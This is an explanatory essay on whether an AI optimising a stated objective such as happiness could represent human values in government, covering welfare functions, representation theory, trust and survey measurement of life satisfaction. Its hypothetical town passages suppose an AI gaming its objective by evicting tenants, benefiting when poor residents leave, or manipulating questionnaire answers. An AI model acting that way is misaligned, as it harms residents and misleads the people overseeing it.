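# Can an AI that optimises a stated objective, such as security or happiness, be trusted to represent human values in government?

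## What would it mean for an AI to govern by a stated objective?

A government that hands part of its work to an artificial intelligence (AI) system has to specify what counts as success. It usually does this by stating an objective, which is a quantity that the system's builders design it, or its users instruct it, to maximise or minimise. A transport department might choose to minimise minutes lost in traffic, and a health ministry might choose to maximise years of healthy life. A government could also choose a broader objective, such as the population's security or happiness, but an objective that broad begins to look like a theory of what government is for.

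Some people already advocate happiness as a goal for AI. *Positive AI* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in 2018 that wellbeing should be the goal of AI, and that Jan Leike, who led a research team at OpenAI, spoke of "flourishing" as the goal. The paper's examples are mostly consumer services such as Netflix and TikTok, which people can stop using if they dislike the effects. People can't opt out of a tax or a planning decision so easily, so an AI that helped make those decisions would affect people who never chose to use it. Judging whether they could trust it to represent their values draws on welfare economics, political philosophy and computer science.

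### A town with a budget

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 residents, the council asks an AI system to spend part of the budget to raise residents' average life satisfaction. That average is the objective. Life satisfaction is a person's overall rating of their own life, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.

The council presumably wants people's lives to go well, but it can't measure that directly, so it posts a questionnaire and works with the answers. The answers are a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of something nobody can measure directly. There will probably be more than one layer of proxies. Van der Maden and colleagues point out that wellbeing changes slowly while AI systems adjust in fast cycles. A system that moves money every week cannot wait for a yearly questionnaire, so its engineers would have to supply a proxy for the answers themselves, such as a forecast based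 on clinic visits, rent arrears and use of the swimming pool.

A thousand answers then have to become one number. A rule that turns the situations of all members of a society into one score or ranking is a social welfare function, and the average is about the simplest there is:

W = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

Here s₁ is the first resident's rating, s₂ the second's, and n the number of residents. The formula determines who gets the money. Suppose 900 residents rate their lives at 7 and a poorer group of 100 rate theirs at 4, so the average is 6.7. The budget will cover only one of two plans. A riverside park would raise the ratings of the 900 by 0.2 points each and do nothing for the 100, who live on the far side of the ring road. Home repairs would raise the ratings of the 100 by 1.5 points each and do nothing for the rest.

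| Rule | Park | Repairs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 6.88 | 6.85 | Park |
| Rating of the worst-off group | 4.0 | 5.5 | Repairs |
| Total points gained, with the poorer group's points counted twice | 180 | 300 | Repairs |

The rows use the same forecasts and differ only in the rule. All three rules depend on the assumption that a 7 means the same for every resident, which many economists have disputed.

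Optimisation is the search among possible actions for the one that scores best on the objective. In symbols, the system picks the action a that makes its forecast of W(a) largest. A clerk could compare two plans by hand. If the council can fund or skip each of twenty projects, there are just over a million possible budgets, and software can score every one. This is attractive because the software may find a combination that no councillor would have thought of, but it may also find one that no councillor would accept. For example, if the 100 poorer residents moved away, the town's average would rise to 7.0, more than either plan achieves, without improving anybody's life. Economists and computer scientists discuss this danger as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target.

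### Why the engineering is not neutral

An engineer might answer that the council should choose the rule, and that the technical job is to build a system that will follow any rule. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, writing in 2020 about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values or intentions), doubted this "simple thesis", as he called the view that we can solve the technical problem first and load the values later.

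His main reason concerns reinforcement learning, a training method in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can over time. Act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is whichever produces the greatest total happiness, has the same structure, so it is easy to build into such a system. Rights are harder to build in, because a right is a claim that an individual can hold against the total. Suppose the town's council wants no tenant to lose a home to raise the average. If the engineers set a penalty of 50 points for each eviction, the system will evict whenever it forecasts a gain of more than 50. If they write an absolute ban, they have to define eviction, and a rent rise that drives a family out may fall outside the definition.

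Gabriel left open whether engineers could overcome this, and he mentioned designs that stop at a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best one. Developers have since trained language models on written principles, a method called Constitutional AI, and written principles can at least name rights explicitly. But the training still converts judgements about those principles into a score that the model learns to raise, so his worry largely remains, though in a different form.

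He also considered systems that learn values from human behaviour without needing a rule in advance. Somebody must still choose whose behaviour goes into the data, and whether to leave out the cruel or the fanatical. People can be wrong about what they ought to do, so a record of what they do cannot establish what they ought to do. In the town, whoever typed the average into the program therefore made a moral decision, possibly with no councillor present.

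### How much the system decides

A good deal depends on how much the council delegates. With the least delegation, the system only advises. It ranks the budgets, and the councillors vote as they please. With more delegation, it carries out a policy that people chose. The council votes to raise average life satisfaction and sets some limits, and the system distributes the money within them. With the most delegation, the system sets the aims as well as the spending, or revises them as it goes, and nobody has to approve its decisions.

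Much of the present discussion concerns the middle degree. The Living Library's *Of the People, by the Algorithm* summarises a study of two cases, the online consultation platform vTaiwan and an algorithm that Austria's employment service, the AMS, designed to profile jobseekers. The study finds that elected representatives shift from taking decisions to designing the systems that take them. For this shift to strengthen representation, the objectives must have explicit democratic authorisation, among other conditions. That is harder than it sounds, because a council can vote for "average life satisfaction" without noticing that this objective favours the park over the repairs.

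Rule by algorithms is called algocracy. Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* notes that few people have argued outright for a total handover of government to AI. A gradual drift seems more likely. If councillors have accepted a system's ranking for six years in a row and no longer employ anyone who can check it, the system is effectively making the decision, even though it is officially still an adviser. An official title doesn't establish how much an AI system governs, even when that title is minister, which Albania gave to one in 2025.

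### What it is to represent somebody

The political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, started from the word's root meaning, which is to make present again somebody who is absent. She then separated several views of how one party can represent another, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* gives the test for each.

On one view, a representative acts in people's interests and is judged by whether the resulting policies serve them. This view suits an optimising system best, but it contains an old dispute about whether to do what people want or what is good for them. Pitkin imagined someone attending a financial conference on behalf of Jones, a man who is bad with figures. Jones himself would give up in despair and probably choose badly, so a delegate who imitated him would not help him. The delegate has to follow either Jones's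 wishes or his welfare, which can conflict.

Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century British politician and writer, leaned heavily towards welfare. On Pitkin's reading, he saw members of Parliament as an elite who discover what is best for the nation and enact it. He also thought that interests such as trade or agriculture exist apart from anyone's opinion of them. Birmingham elected no members, but Burke held that Bristol's members could represent it because both towns lived by trade. A system that computes the best budget for a town does the job that Burke reserved for his "natural aristocracy". Unlike Burke's fixed interests, the system draws on what individuals report about their own lives. Yet a satisfaction score records how content a resident is, not what she wants done. She may rate her life at 8 and still be furious about the closing of the library. *Political Representation*, an article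 in the journal *Raisons politiques*, requires a representative to act in people's interests and respond to their wishes, which rules out acting as an independent expert. A system that uses only satisfaction scores does not meet that standard, even if its budgets are good.

Representation can also mean resemblance, in which case a parliament represents the public when its members are like the public in the ways that matter. Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow* sees this idea behind the current interest in assemblies of citizens picked by lottery, and suggests that it appeals to engineers, perhaps because resemblance can be measured. No AI system has lived in the town or relied on its services, but one might still copy the residents' opinions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) describes a digital stand-in that knows a citizen's political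 preferences and votes on every issue for them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) grants that such agents could reflect a person's preferences more faithfully than politicians do, but objects that democratic politics also changes preferences. People sometimes change what they want after arguing with their neighbours, and a copy of their earlier opinions would miss that.

In the remaining sense that matters here, the formal one, a representative holds an office because people authorised it, and must answer to them afterwards. This view sets no standard of good performance, so whether someone represents a district depends on being elected, not on being wise. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes between answering to people by explaining what one did and by facing a penalty for doing it badly. It is unclear what would count as a penalty for software. Mansbridge puts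 less weight on penalties than on choosing someone who already has their own reasons to do what the voters want, and AI alignment could be read as an attempt to build such a candidate. Even then, she expects the representative to give reasons and, ideally, to take questions.

### Trust and reliance

Residents might use the system for years without trusting it, as people use alarm clocks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* uses the clock as an example of mere reliance, because its owner may feel disappointed when it breaks but has no reason to feel betrayed. Trusting somebody means relying on their competence and willingness, while leaving them enough freedom to let one down. Close supervision therefore replaces trust, since a person who checks every step is relying on the checks.

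Philosophers disagree about what kind of willingness trustworthiness requires. The political theorist Russell Hardin held that people are trustworthy when they take the other party's interests into account because maintaining the relationship is in their own interest. One objection is that an employer might treat the women on his staff well only because he likes to have them near and fantasise about them. His conduct is reliable, but the women would stop trusting him if they knew the reason. A system that serves residents only while doing so raises its score is similar. In ordinary weeks, what raises the score also serves the residents, so nobody can tell this system from one that cares about them.

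The word "trust" may apply to an AI, although some would say it can't because a machine has no will, good or bad. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* reports a view on which people can only rely on machinery but can trust agents, "natural or artificial", where the idea of a will is broad enough to cover firms and government bodies. Whether present AI systems qualify is an open question. For public purposes, a simpler test is enough. Trust is warranted when there is good evidence that the system is competent and that it will keep to people's interests in cases nobody checks or foresaw, including those where it could score higher by doing something else. Ten years of rising satisfaction figures would be a fair reason to rely on the town's system, but weaker evidence about those cases.

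### Four conditions

The town's residents would be right to trust such a system with their values only if it met four conditions. It could meet any three of them and still fail the fourth.

1. The objective is what people value. Gabriel distinguished what people instruct, intend, choose, would choose if well informed, benefit from, and believe to be right, and an objective may match one of these and miss another. Life satisfaction could leave out fairness, or the claims of people not yet born, or a wood that nobody visits.

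2. The measure captures the objective. If the residents who expect nothing from the council throw the questionnaire away, the average describes the others.

3. The system pursues the objective and not merely the score. Even with a sound questionnaire, it might turn out cheaper to influence how people fill it in than to mend their roofs.

4. The system has the right to decide. This is a matter of legitimacy, the right to make binding decisions for others, and a flawless budget does not obviously confer it. The condition weighs little on a system that only advises, since the councillors keep the decision and voters can remove them. It weighs most where the system chooses the aims itself and nobody in the town can overrule it.

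## Is happiness too subjective to measure?

People who doubt that a happiness score of 7 means the same for every resident of the town often say that happiness is subjective. They mean at least four different things by this, most of which would not stop anyone from measuring happiness.

### Four meanings of "subjective"

People who call happiness subjective sometimes mean that it exists only in somebody's mind. That is true, more or less by definition, but it doesn't prevent measurement. Pain also exists only in a mind, and doctors still ask patients to rate it from 0 to 10, then ask again after giving them a drug. The ratings only need to rise and fall with the pain. Happiness is one of many things that statisticians call latent variables, which they can't observe directly but which affect things they can observe.

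It is plausible that people know their own feelings better than anyone else does, which is a good reason to ask them. The stronger claim that only they can know their feelings would rule out measurement, because nobody else could ever have a reason to believe or doubt their answers. But that claim is hard to accept, because people often notice that a friend is miserable, sometimes before the friend admits it.

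Happiness is also subjective in the sense that different things make different people happy. A new pool might matter a lot to a resident who swims every morning and little to one who never swims. This makes it harder to predict what the pool would do for the town, but the council can still measure the result without knowing what makes each resident happy. If anything, these differences are a reason to ask people how happy they are rather than have officials list the goods that every life should contain. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (2025), survey respondents read that the life satisfaction scale is useful because each person can rate their life by what is personally important to them.

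Finally, people who call happiness subjective may mean that what counts as a good life depends on the person living it. A council can still record how residents rate their lives, but this affects what the ratings mean. In *Happiness and Public Choice*, the economists Frey and Stutzer (2010) state that a rating can stand in for a person's welfare only if it reflects the standards that person wants to live by. A woman might rate her life at 4 because she never became the doctor her father wanted her to be, yet think on reflection that his wishes were a bad guide. Frey and Stutzer add that different measures suit different people, because some care most about how life feels from moment to moment and others about how they judge it as a whole. If they are right, no single question captures everyone's idea of welfare, even if everyone answers it accurately.

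### What the surveys ask

Researchers mostly measure momentary feeling, life satisfaction, and a sense of meaning. To measure momentary feeling, they can contact people during the day and ask how they feel at that moment (the experience sampling method), or ask them to go back over a day and report how they felt at various times (the day reconstruction method). Researchers can use the answers to calculate the U-index ("U" for unpleasant), the fraction of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. These methods are expensive, so large surveys usually ask simpler questions. The UK's Office for National Statistics, for example, asks people how happy and how anxious they felt yesterday.

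The standard life satisfaction question in Britain is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", with answers from 0 to 10. A variant, the Cantril ladder, asks people where they stand on an imagined ladder with the best possible life at the top and the worst at the bottom. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) collected 28,522 estimates from economics papers on wellbeing, and 77% of them used life satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer consider life satisfaction the best widely available approximation to welfare, partly because it performs well for what it costs.

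The British statisticians measure meaning by asking people how far they feel that the things they do in life are worthwhile. Longer questionnaires on flourishing add items on purpose, relationships and personal growth. The idea behind these questions goes back to Aristotle, who thought that a good life consists of living and acting well. Such a life can include a fair amount of discomfort. The parent of a newborn, for example, might say that yesterday was miserable and still find life very worthwhile. Most of the evidence in the debate over measurement concerns life satisfaction and may not apply to meaning.

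Different measures of well-being can give conflicting results. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) estimated life satisfaction and happiness from 2.6 billion social media posts in the United States. Rural counties showed more life satisfaction than urban ones but less happiness. Higher household income was associated with higher life satisfaction but had no consistent relationship with happiness. Social media posts are weaker evidence than survey answers. Still, if the pattern is real, a system that maximises life satisfaction would prioritise different counties from one that maximises happiness.

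People can interpret even a single question in different ways. Somebody who rates her satisfaction with life may be thinking of this month or her whole life, and of herself or her family. Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, asked respondents what they had in mind when they answered. They also found that researchers make inconsistent assumptions about this, sometimes with the same dataset. A council could reduce the ambiguity by specifying a period, such as the past year.

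### Whether the answers track anything

A good deal of evidence suggests that people's answers about their happiness are informative. Frey and Stutzer report that the answers are moderately stable when researchers ask again, and that they change when people's circumstances do. People who call themselves happy smile more in company, sleep better and are less likely to kill themselves. Their friends, relatives and spouses also rate them as happy. This agreement is especially useful evidence against the claim that feelings are strictly private, because it comes from people other than the one answering.

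The answers also vary with people's job security, which would be odd if they were meaningless. Frey and Stutzer describe a study in which Luechinger and co-authors followed workers in West Germany from 1984 to 2004, while regional unemployment ranged from about 4% to almost 20%. A rise from the lowest rate to the highest lowered the life satisfaction of private-sector employees by 0.56 points on the 0 to 10 scale. The fall was about a third smaller for public-sector employees, and civil servants showed no fall, presumably because their jobs were safer.

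People's satisfaction with things such as a job or a home also predicts whether they later leave them, as Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald showed in 2022 in work that Kaiser and Lepinteur cite. The relationship was close to a straight line, so a fall in satisfaction from 8 to 7 changed the chance of leaving by roughly as much as a fall from 4 to 3. This is some evidence that each step on the scale represents about the same difference in feeling. It isn't conclusive, because the link between true feelings and leaving might be curved, and the way people use the scale might be curved in a way that cancels this out.

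The people surveyed in these studies had little to gain by distorting their answers. In *The Use of Happiness Research for Public Policy*, Frey and Stutzer (2011) see no reason to expect strategic answers as long as nobody ties the statistics to a specific policy goal, but the town's council has done so.

### Comparing one person with another

A person's answers may track her own feelings perfectly without showing how her feelings compare with her neighbour's. The economist Lionel Robbins made the classic objection to such comparisons in 1932. People's choices show which of two things each person prefers, but not whether one person gains more than another. Robbins thought economists need only this ranking of preferences to explain how people act when resources are scarce.

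Suppose a man by the river insists that he feels everything twice as intensely as other people, so the park would do him twice as much good as the council thinks. He would prefer the park to the repairs whether or not this was true, so his choice can't show whether he is right. He might also rate his life at 7 either way, because he has only his own feelings to compare it with.

Economists largely accepted the objection. "Utility" once meant something close to happiness, but it came to mean the satisfaction of preferences. The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* recounts that economists effectively gave up on measuring or comparing feelings, and that their interest began to return only in the 1970s.

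Robbins was right that choices alone can't settle the matter, but it is less clear how much follows from this. People often compare feelings without proof, as a nurse does when she decides who needs morphine first. They rely on behaviour and circumstances, and on the assumption that people who are alike in most ways probably feel alike too. Someone who rejects that assumption has to give up much more than happiness surveys. He could not say, for instance, that a torture victim suffers more than the torturer enjoys himself. The man by the river could be telling the truth, but his neighbours could all make the same claim, and the council has no reason to believe him over them.

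### An order without distances

A more technical objection applies even if everyone experiences happiness and uses the scale in the same way. An 8 is better than a 7 and a 7 is better than a 6, but the two steps may not be the same size. If they aren't, averaging the numbers can give the wrong answer. The economists Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that researchers can almost never establish which of two groups is happier on average without strong extra assumptions.

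Which of two groups is happier on average can depend on how their survey answers correspond to true happiness. Suppose everyone in group A answers 5, while half the members of group B answer 2 and half answer 9. B has the higher average, 5.5 against 5. But if true happiness is the square root of the answer, A's average becomes √5, or 2.24, and B's becomes (√2 + √9) / 2, or 2.21, so A is the happier group. Taking the square root keeps everyone in the same order and changes only the distances between them.

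Counting how many members of each group have reached or passed each level of the scale shows why.

| Part of the scale | Share of A that has climbed it | Share of B that has climbed it | Height in plain points | Height in square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2 to 5 | 100% | 50% | 3 | 0.82 |
| From 5 to 9 | 0% | 50% | 4 | 0.76 |

B leads only when the upper part is taller than the lower part, because its lead is half the height of the upper part minus half the height of the lower part. In plain points, the lead is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. In square roots, it is 0.38 − 0.41, slightly below zero, so B falls behind.

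One group is happier on average than another, however the steps of the scale are spaced, if a larger share of that group has reached each step above the lowest. Bond and Lang had already argued that this condition almost always fails in large samples, because the group that is generally behind will be ahead somewhere on the scale. They tested the condition in nine prominent areas of happiness research and rejected it.

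Researchers usually get round the problem by assuming a shape for the distribution of true happiness, but Bond and Lang showed that the conclusion can depend on which shape they assume. One of their cases is Moving to Opportunity, an American experiment that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. Whether it made people happier depends on whether happiness follows a bell curve or a lognormal curve, which has a long tail at the top. Whether men have become happier relative to women depends on the same thing. So does the Easterlin paradox, the finding that richer people are happier than poorer people in the same country although countries don't become happier as they become richer. Fabian et al. (2024) point out that this implies most basic results on life satisfaction would be unreliable. They also note that psychologists have long argued over whether scales like this measure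 how far apart levels of happiness are or only put them in order.

Lang advised looking beyond national income to indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage (Medical Xpress, 2019). These have natural units, but a council that used them would still have to decide how many cases of asthma are as bad as one early death, which is also a comparison between people. Suicides in a town of 1,000 are too rare to guide a yearly budget. Bond thought several measures were better than one, although he said in a Purdue University press release that a single summary score is "a really seductive thing" (Paul, 2019).

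### How unequal the steps are

Bond and Lang established that reversals are possible, but not how strangely people would have to use the scale to cause one. Much of the later work deals with that question. If the trailing group is ahead only on the top step, and only by a little, that step would have to represent an enormous difference in happiness to change the result.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2021), in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*, argued that reversals usually require people to use the scale very unevenly, and that evidence from psychology and economics suggests they use it roughly evenly. In a large German household survey, they found that for a wide range of commonly studied characteristics, stretching the steps either could not reverse the effect on happiness or could do so only implausibly.

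Kaiser and Lepinteur turned this into a measurement in a version of their paper from June 2026. They describe a way of using the scale by its gaps, meaning the distances between neighbouring answers, and score it with a quantity C:

C = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (largest standard deviation the gaps could have)

C is 0 when all the steps are equal and 1 when a single step takes up the whole distance from worst to best. The square root in the earlier example has a C of about 0.25 on the full scale from 0 to 10. But a much less uneven scale, with a C of only 0.04, is enough to put group A ahead in that example, because the two averages are close and the answers in B are so spread out.

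Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States in April 2026 to find out how people use the scale. Each respondent answered the life satisfaction question and then arranged sliders on a line, one for each number, so that the distances between them matched what the respondent had meant by the numbers. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. Among respondents who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was about 0.17. Around 36% said they intended the steps to be exactly equal, and very few had a C above 0.5.

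This relies on people knowing how they use a scale, which they may never have thought about. Kaiser and Lepinteur therefore also tested something they could check. They asked people to rate their height from 0 to 10, then asked for their actual height and compared the two. This gave a C of about 0.14 for height, and the same comparison for weight gave 0.17 in one survey and 0.24 in another. People who rate their height evenly might still rate their lives unevenly, but the similar results from different methods are reassuring.

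Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran the analyses in 73 papers from leading economics journals and looked for the mildest stretching of the scale that would reverse the sign of each effect. They could reverse about 60% of the estimates if they allowed any stretching, and about 25% if they kept C within its plausible range of 0.15 to 0.20. Most of the estimates in that 25% concerned background variables that the papers never discussed. Among the results that the papers' conclusions depended on, plausible stretching reversed virtually none that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

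Bond and Lang's objection therefore holds in principle but matters less in practice than it first seems to. It also applies to scales that measure other things. Among papers in the top five economics journals, unlimited stretching could reverse 41% of estimates about wellbeing, 56% of those about attitudes to risk and 58% of those about trust. An economist who refuses to use happiness scales for this reason should probably also refuse to use many others. However, about 85% of the weaker results, those with p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, stop being significant under plausible stretching.

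### Whether one person's 7 is another's

Two residents' happiness scores may not be fairly comparable even if both use equal steps on the scale. One might start higher and say 8 when the other would say 6 for the same level of happiness.

The philosopher Michael Plant has given a theoretical reason to expect people to use scales in the same way. He appeals to Schelling points, which are choices people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to make them. Two friends who lose each other in a station, for example, might both go to the main clock. Someone given a 0 to 10 scale without instructions wants her answer to be understood, so she has a reason to read the scale in the most obvious way, and so does everyone else. Plant described the evidence in *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* as "thin-ish". Many of the slider respondents wanted equal steps, which fits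 his argument but doesn't show that people agree about what a 10 is.

An older method of checking uses vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. Respondents in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction*, for example, guessed the life satisfaction of five people from descriptions of their careers, relationships and fitness. If one respondent rates every imaginary person higher than another respondent does, she may be a generous rater, and researchers can lower her rating of her own life to compensate. One problem is that people fill in details that the descriptions leave out, often from their own experience. A lonely respondent may imagine a good marriage as better than it is.

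Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, found a way to avoid some of this. Alongside vignettes, they asked people to rate things such as the darkness of a circle on a screen, using the same scale from 0 to 100 as for their lives. Since everyone saw the same circle, differences in the ratings reveal differences in how people use the scale. Benjamin and colleagues found that they could describe each person by a shift and a stretch:

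answer = shift + stretch × (the answer an average respondent would give)

Someone with a shift of 35 and a stretch of 0.5 would say 70 when the average respondent says 70, but 55 when the average respondent says 40. She sounds as cheerful as others about good things and more cheerful about bad ones.

Benjamin and colleagues recruited their main sample of 3,358 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. People who gave higher ratings to the circles and vignettes also tended to rate their own lives higher, so some of the variation in reported wellbeing comes from rating habits. These habits differed between demographic groups, but differed more within them. Correcting for the habits more than halved the variance in wellbeing across the sample, once the researchers had also removed random response errors. A council that took the raw answers at face value would probably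 overestimate how unequal its residents' lives are.

The correction barely changed the estimated links between life satisfaction and characteristics such as age or income, but it changed several of the links with anxiety. This is because people used the scale more similarly around the average answer for life satisfaction than around the average answer for anxiety. On the calibration questions, many groups agreed closely when the average rating was near 70 but diverged when it was near 55. If the same holds when people rate their own lives, the town's comparison is least reliable where it matters most, among the poorer residents at 4.

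The correction has limits. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that about three-fifths of the variation in scale use is common to all kinds of question. The rest is specific to particular subjects, so asking more questions about circles won't remove it from answers about life satisfaction. Mechanical Turk workers are also an unusual group. Kaiser, who reviewed the paper for The Unjournal's *Evaluation package*, called the method a major innovation but wanted to see it tried on more diverse and reliable samples.

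### What the town could compare

The council could be fairly confident about whether something large makes life better or worse. Kaiser and Lepinteur analysed about 1.2 million responses to an American survey that used the ladder question. No stretching of the scale could make unemployment look good for people or higher income look bad.

It is much harder to compare the sizes of two effects. In the same data, assuming equal steps on the scale, a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 more a year to make up for being unemployed. With plausible uneven steps, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. The range was wider still across nine published studies, in which unemployment did between two and five times as much harm as multiplying income by about 2.7 did good.

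A budget depends on this kind of comparison. In the town, the park produces 180 points for the residents at 7, and the repairs produce 150 points for the residents at 4. The park is the better choice if all points are equal, but the repairs are better if points low on the scale are worth over a fifth more than points high up. Under the square-root rule, the low points are worth slightly more than that, so the repairs are better. The WELLBY, a unit that counts one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, has the same weakness because it treats all points as equal.

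The council could avoid the problem by using the median, the rating of the resident in the middle. Stretching the scale doesn't change the order of the ratings, so it never changes which of two groups has the higher median. But the middle resident in this town is one of the 900 who rate their lives at 7, so the median would stay at 7 even if the system left every leaking roof among the poorer 100 unrepaired or made them all worse.

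Comparisons over time are less reliable than they look. If residents rate their lives at 7 again a few years after losing the swimming pool, they may have recovered, or their idea of a 7 may have changed. When Benjamin and colleagues tested people again after a median of seven weeks, about half of the variation in the shift and nearly 90% of the variation in the stretch had persisted. Over several years, people's use of the scale might change more, and a system that tracked only average ratings could not distinguish that from a real change in happiness.

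Decisions about individuals have the weakest support. Benjamin and colleagues found that one person's corrected score is biased and noisy when it relies on a realistic number of calibration questions, so they corrected averages and other statistics for whole groups instead. Even with good evidence that damp housing makes people unhappy, the town's system could have little basis for putting a tenant who answered 4 ahead of a neighbour who answered 5 in the queue for repairs.

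## Should a government aim at happiness at all?

Even if the town's council could compare its residents' happiness perfectly, it would still need a reason to aim at happiness rather than jobs, clean streets or good schools. The usual reason is that those things matter because of what they do for people's lives. On this view, they are proxies for how well people's lives are going, and life satisfaction is a closer proxy.

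### From Bentham to Layard

The idea that governments should aim at happiness took its most famous form in 1776, when the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote that societies should seek the greatest happiness of the greatest number. Many economists of the next century agreed. From about 1930 to 1990, most economists followed Lionel Robbins and stopped trying to measure feelings, but *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019) treats those years as a short break in a long tradition.

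Richard Layard, a British economist and one of the paper's four authors, had already revived the political claim in a 2005 book. Frey and Gallus (2013), in *Political economy of happiness*, quote him: "We need a revolution in government. Happiness should become the goal of policy". The four economists call their position mainly utilitarian, with an element of contract. In their view, citizens should broadly agree that the government exists for their combined wellbeing, and the government should then judge policies by their results.

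They want to measure those results by citizens' own ratings, because the alternatives leave more of the judgement to others. An official who built an index out of life expectancy, literacy and income would have to decide how much each counts. Economists could instead ask what people would pay for a benefit, but a pound matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. If a rich family would pay £500 to be rid of aircraft noise and a poor family could spare only £50, measuring in pounds would make the noise seem ten times as bad for the rich family.

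People also seem to care about happiness when they choose for themselves. Frijters and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people considered imaginary choices, such as whether to take a job with more pay but less sleep, and said which option would make them happier and which they would take. In 16 of the 17 scenarios, at most a quarter of people chose the option they thought would make them less happy. Students in the experiment also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life, including social status and control over their lives. Happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, and adding the other eleven raised this to only 41%, although some of them did have an effect of their own. People might give happiness less weight when deciding whether to care for a sick parent than when choosing between pay and sleep.

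### What a happier government would fund

A government that took life satisfaction seriously would probably spend more on mental health. Frijters and colleagues present British survey data in which seven factors together explain 19% of the differences in adults' life satisfaction. Diagnosed depression or anxiety accounts for 46% of the explained part, income for 10% and years of education for 1%.

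These shares are only a rough guide to priorities. Dissatisfaction with life is close to being a symptom of depression, so the two would correlate anyway. The shares also understate the importance of factors that hardly vary. Clean water would score near zero in Britain, however much it matters, because almost everyone has it. In the researchers' comparison of countries, where incomes differ more, income accounts for 49% of the explained variation.

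Estimates of what happens when somebody's circumstances change are more useful for a budget. Frijters and colleagues propose that governments keep an open list of the best current estimates, which critics could replace only by producing better ones. The first version of the list includes these figures for Britain.

| Change in a person's life | Effect on life satisfaction (0 to 10) |
|---|---|
| From depression to full mental health | +0.71 |
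| From single to living with a partner | +0.28 |
| Doubling of household income | +0.14 |
| One more year of compulsory schooling | −0.03 |
| From work to unemployment | −0.46 |
| From good to poor physical health | −1.08 |

Some of these estimates could change substantially. A Swedish study of 3,362 lottery winners, whose prizes averaged close to $100,000, found that a 10% rise in lifetime income added about 0.04 points a year, even two decades later. Frijters and colleagues say this is easily twice the effect that researchers usually find when they compare richer and poorer people. The schooling figure is even less certain. In *Happiness and Public Policy*, a reply to their paper, Stutzer (2019) points out that an earlier study of the same British school reform found that the extra year of schooling made people more satisfied. An AI system that took the −0.03 at face value would recommend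 letting children leave school earlier, whereas a minister would probably ask what was wrong with the study.

### Counting in WELLBYs

The WELLBY grew out of a unit in health economics, the quality-adjusted life year or QALY, which stands for one year of life in full health. British officials already compare medicines by what they cost per QALY. The WELLBY extends the idea from health to the whole of life:

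WELLBYs = people affected × change in life satisfaction × years the change lasts

Suppose a government has two proposals that cost £1 million each. One pays for therapy, and the other improves a road that many people use but nobody thinks about much.

| | Therapy | Road |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 500 | 20,000 |
| Points gained by each | 1 | 0.02 |
| Years the gain lasts | 2 | 1 |
| WELLBYs | 1,000 | 400 |
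| Cost of each WELLBY | £1,000 | £2,500 |

Frijters and colleagues would have officials rank every proposal by the happiness it buys per pound, then work down the list until the money runs out. The last proposal to get funding sets a pass mark, which they write as λ:

extra happiness / net cost > λ

If the last successful proposal costs £2,000 per WELLBY, λ is 0.0005 WELLBYs per pound. The therapy passes because it produces 0.001 WELLBYs per pound, while the road produces 0.0004 and fails. Once officials know λ, each department can test its own ideas without seeing anyone else's. Savings elsewhere are subtracted from a proposal's cost. If the therapy gets some patients back to work and saves £200,000 in benefits, each WELLBY costs £800 instead of £1,000.

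The therapy stays ahead unless its average gain is below 0.4 points, so a fairly large error wouldn't change the ranking. The road's figure is harder to trust. Life satisfaction typically has a standard deviation of around 2 points across people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.02 at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 157,000 people with the road and as many without it. The same test of the therapy would need about 63 patients in each group. Only 20,000 people use the road, so an estimate of its effect would have to come from a model. A government that insisted on direct evidence would therefore tend to favour large benefits to a few people over small benefits to many.

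The formula also leaves some moral choices open. Bentham would count every point equally, but many people would give more weight to points gained by the miserable, and Frijters and colleagues suggest asking the public how much more. To compare the therapy with an ambulance service, the government also has to decide which rating is no better than being dead. If it is 0, an extra year for somebody at 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs. One small study of British respondents put it at about 2, which makes the same year worth 5. A year lived at 1 then has a negative value, so simply adding up points would count that person's early death as an improvement.

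### Britain, Bhutan and New Zealand

Britain has put the WELLBY into official guidance, though in a different form from the one Frijters and colleagues wanted. HM Treasury's 2021 *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* explains how officials can use wellbeing evidence when they assess a proposal. In the UK government's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper*, officials preferred to convert effects on life satisfaction into money and add them to an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They wanted a value roughly consistent with the one the government already used for a QALY, and the Treasury settled on £13,000 per WELLBY in 2019 prices, within a range of £10,000 to £16,000.

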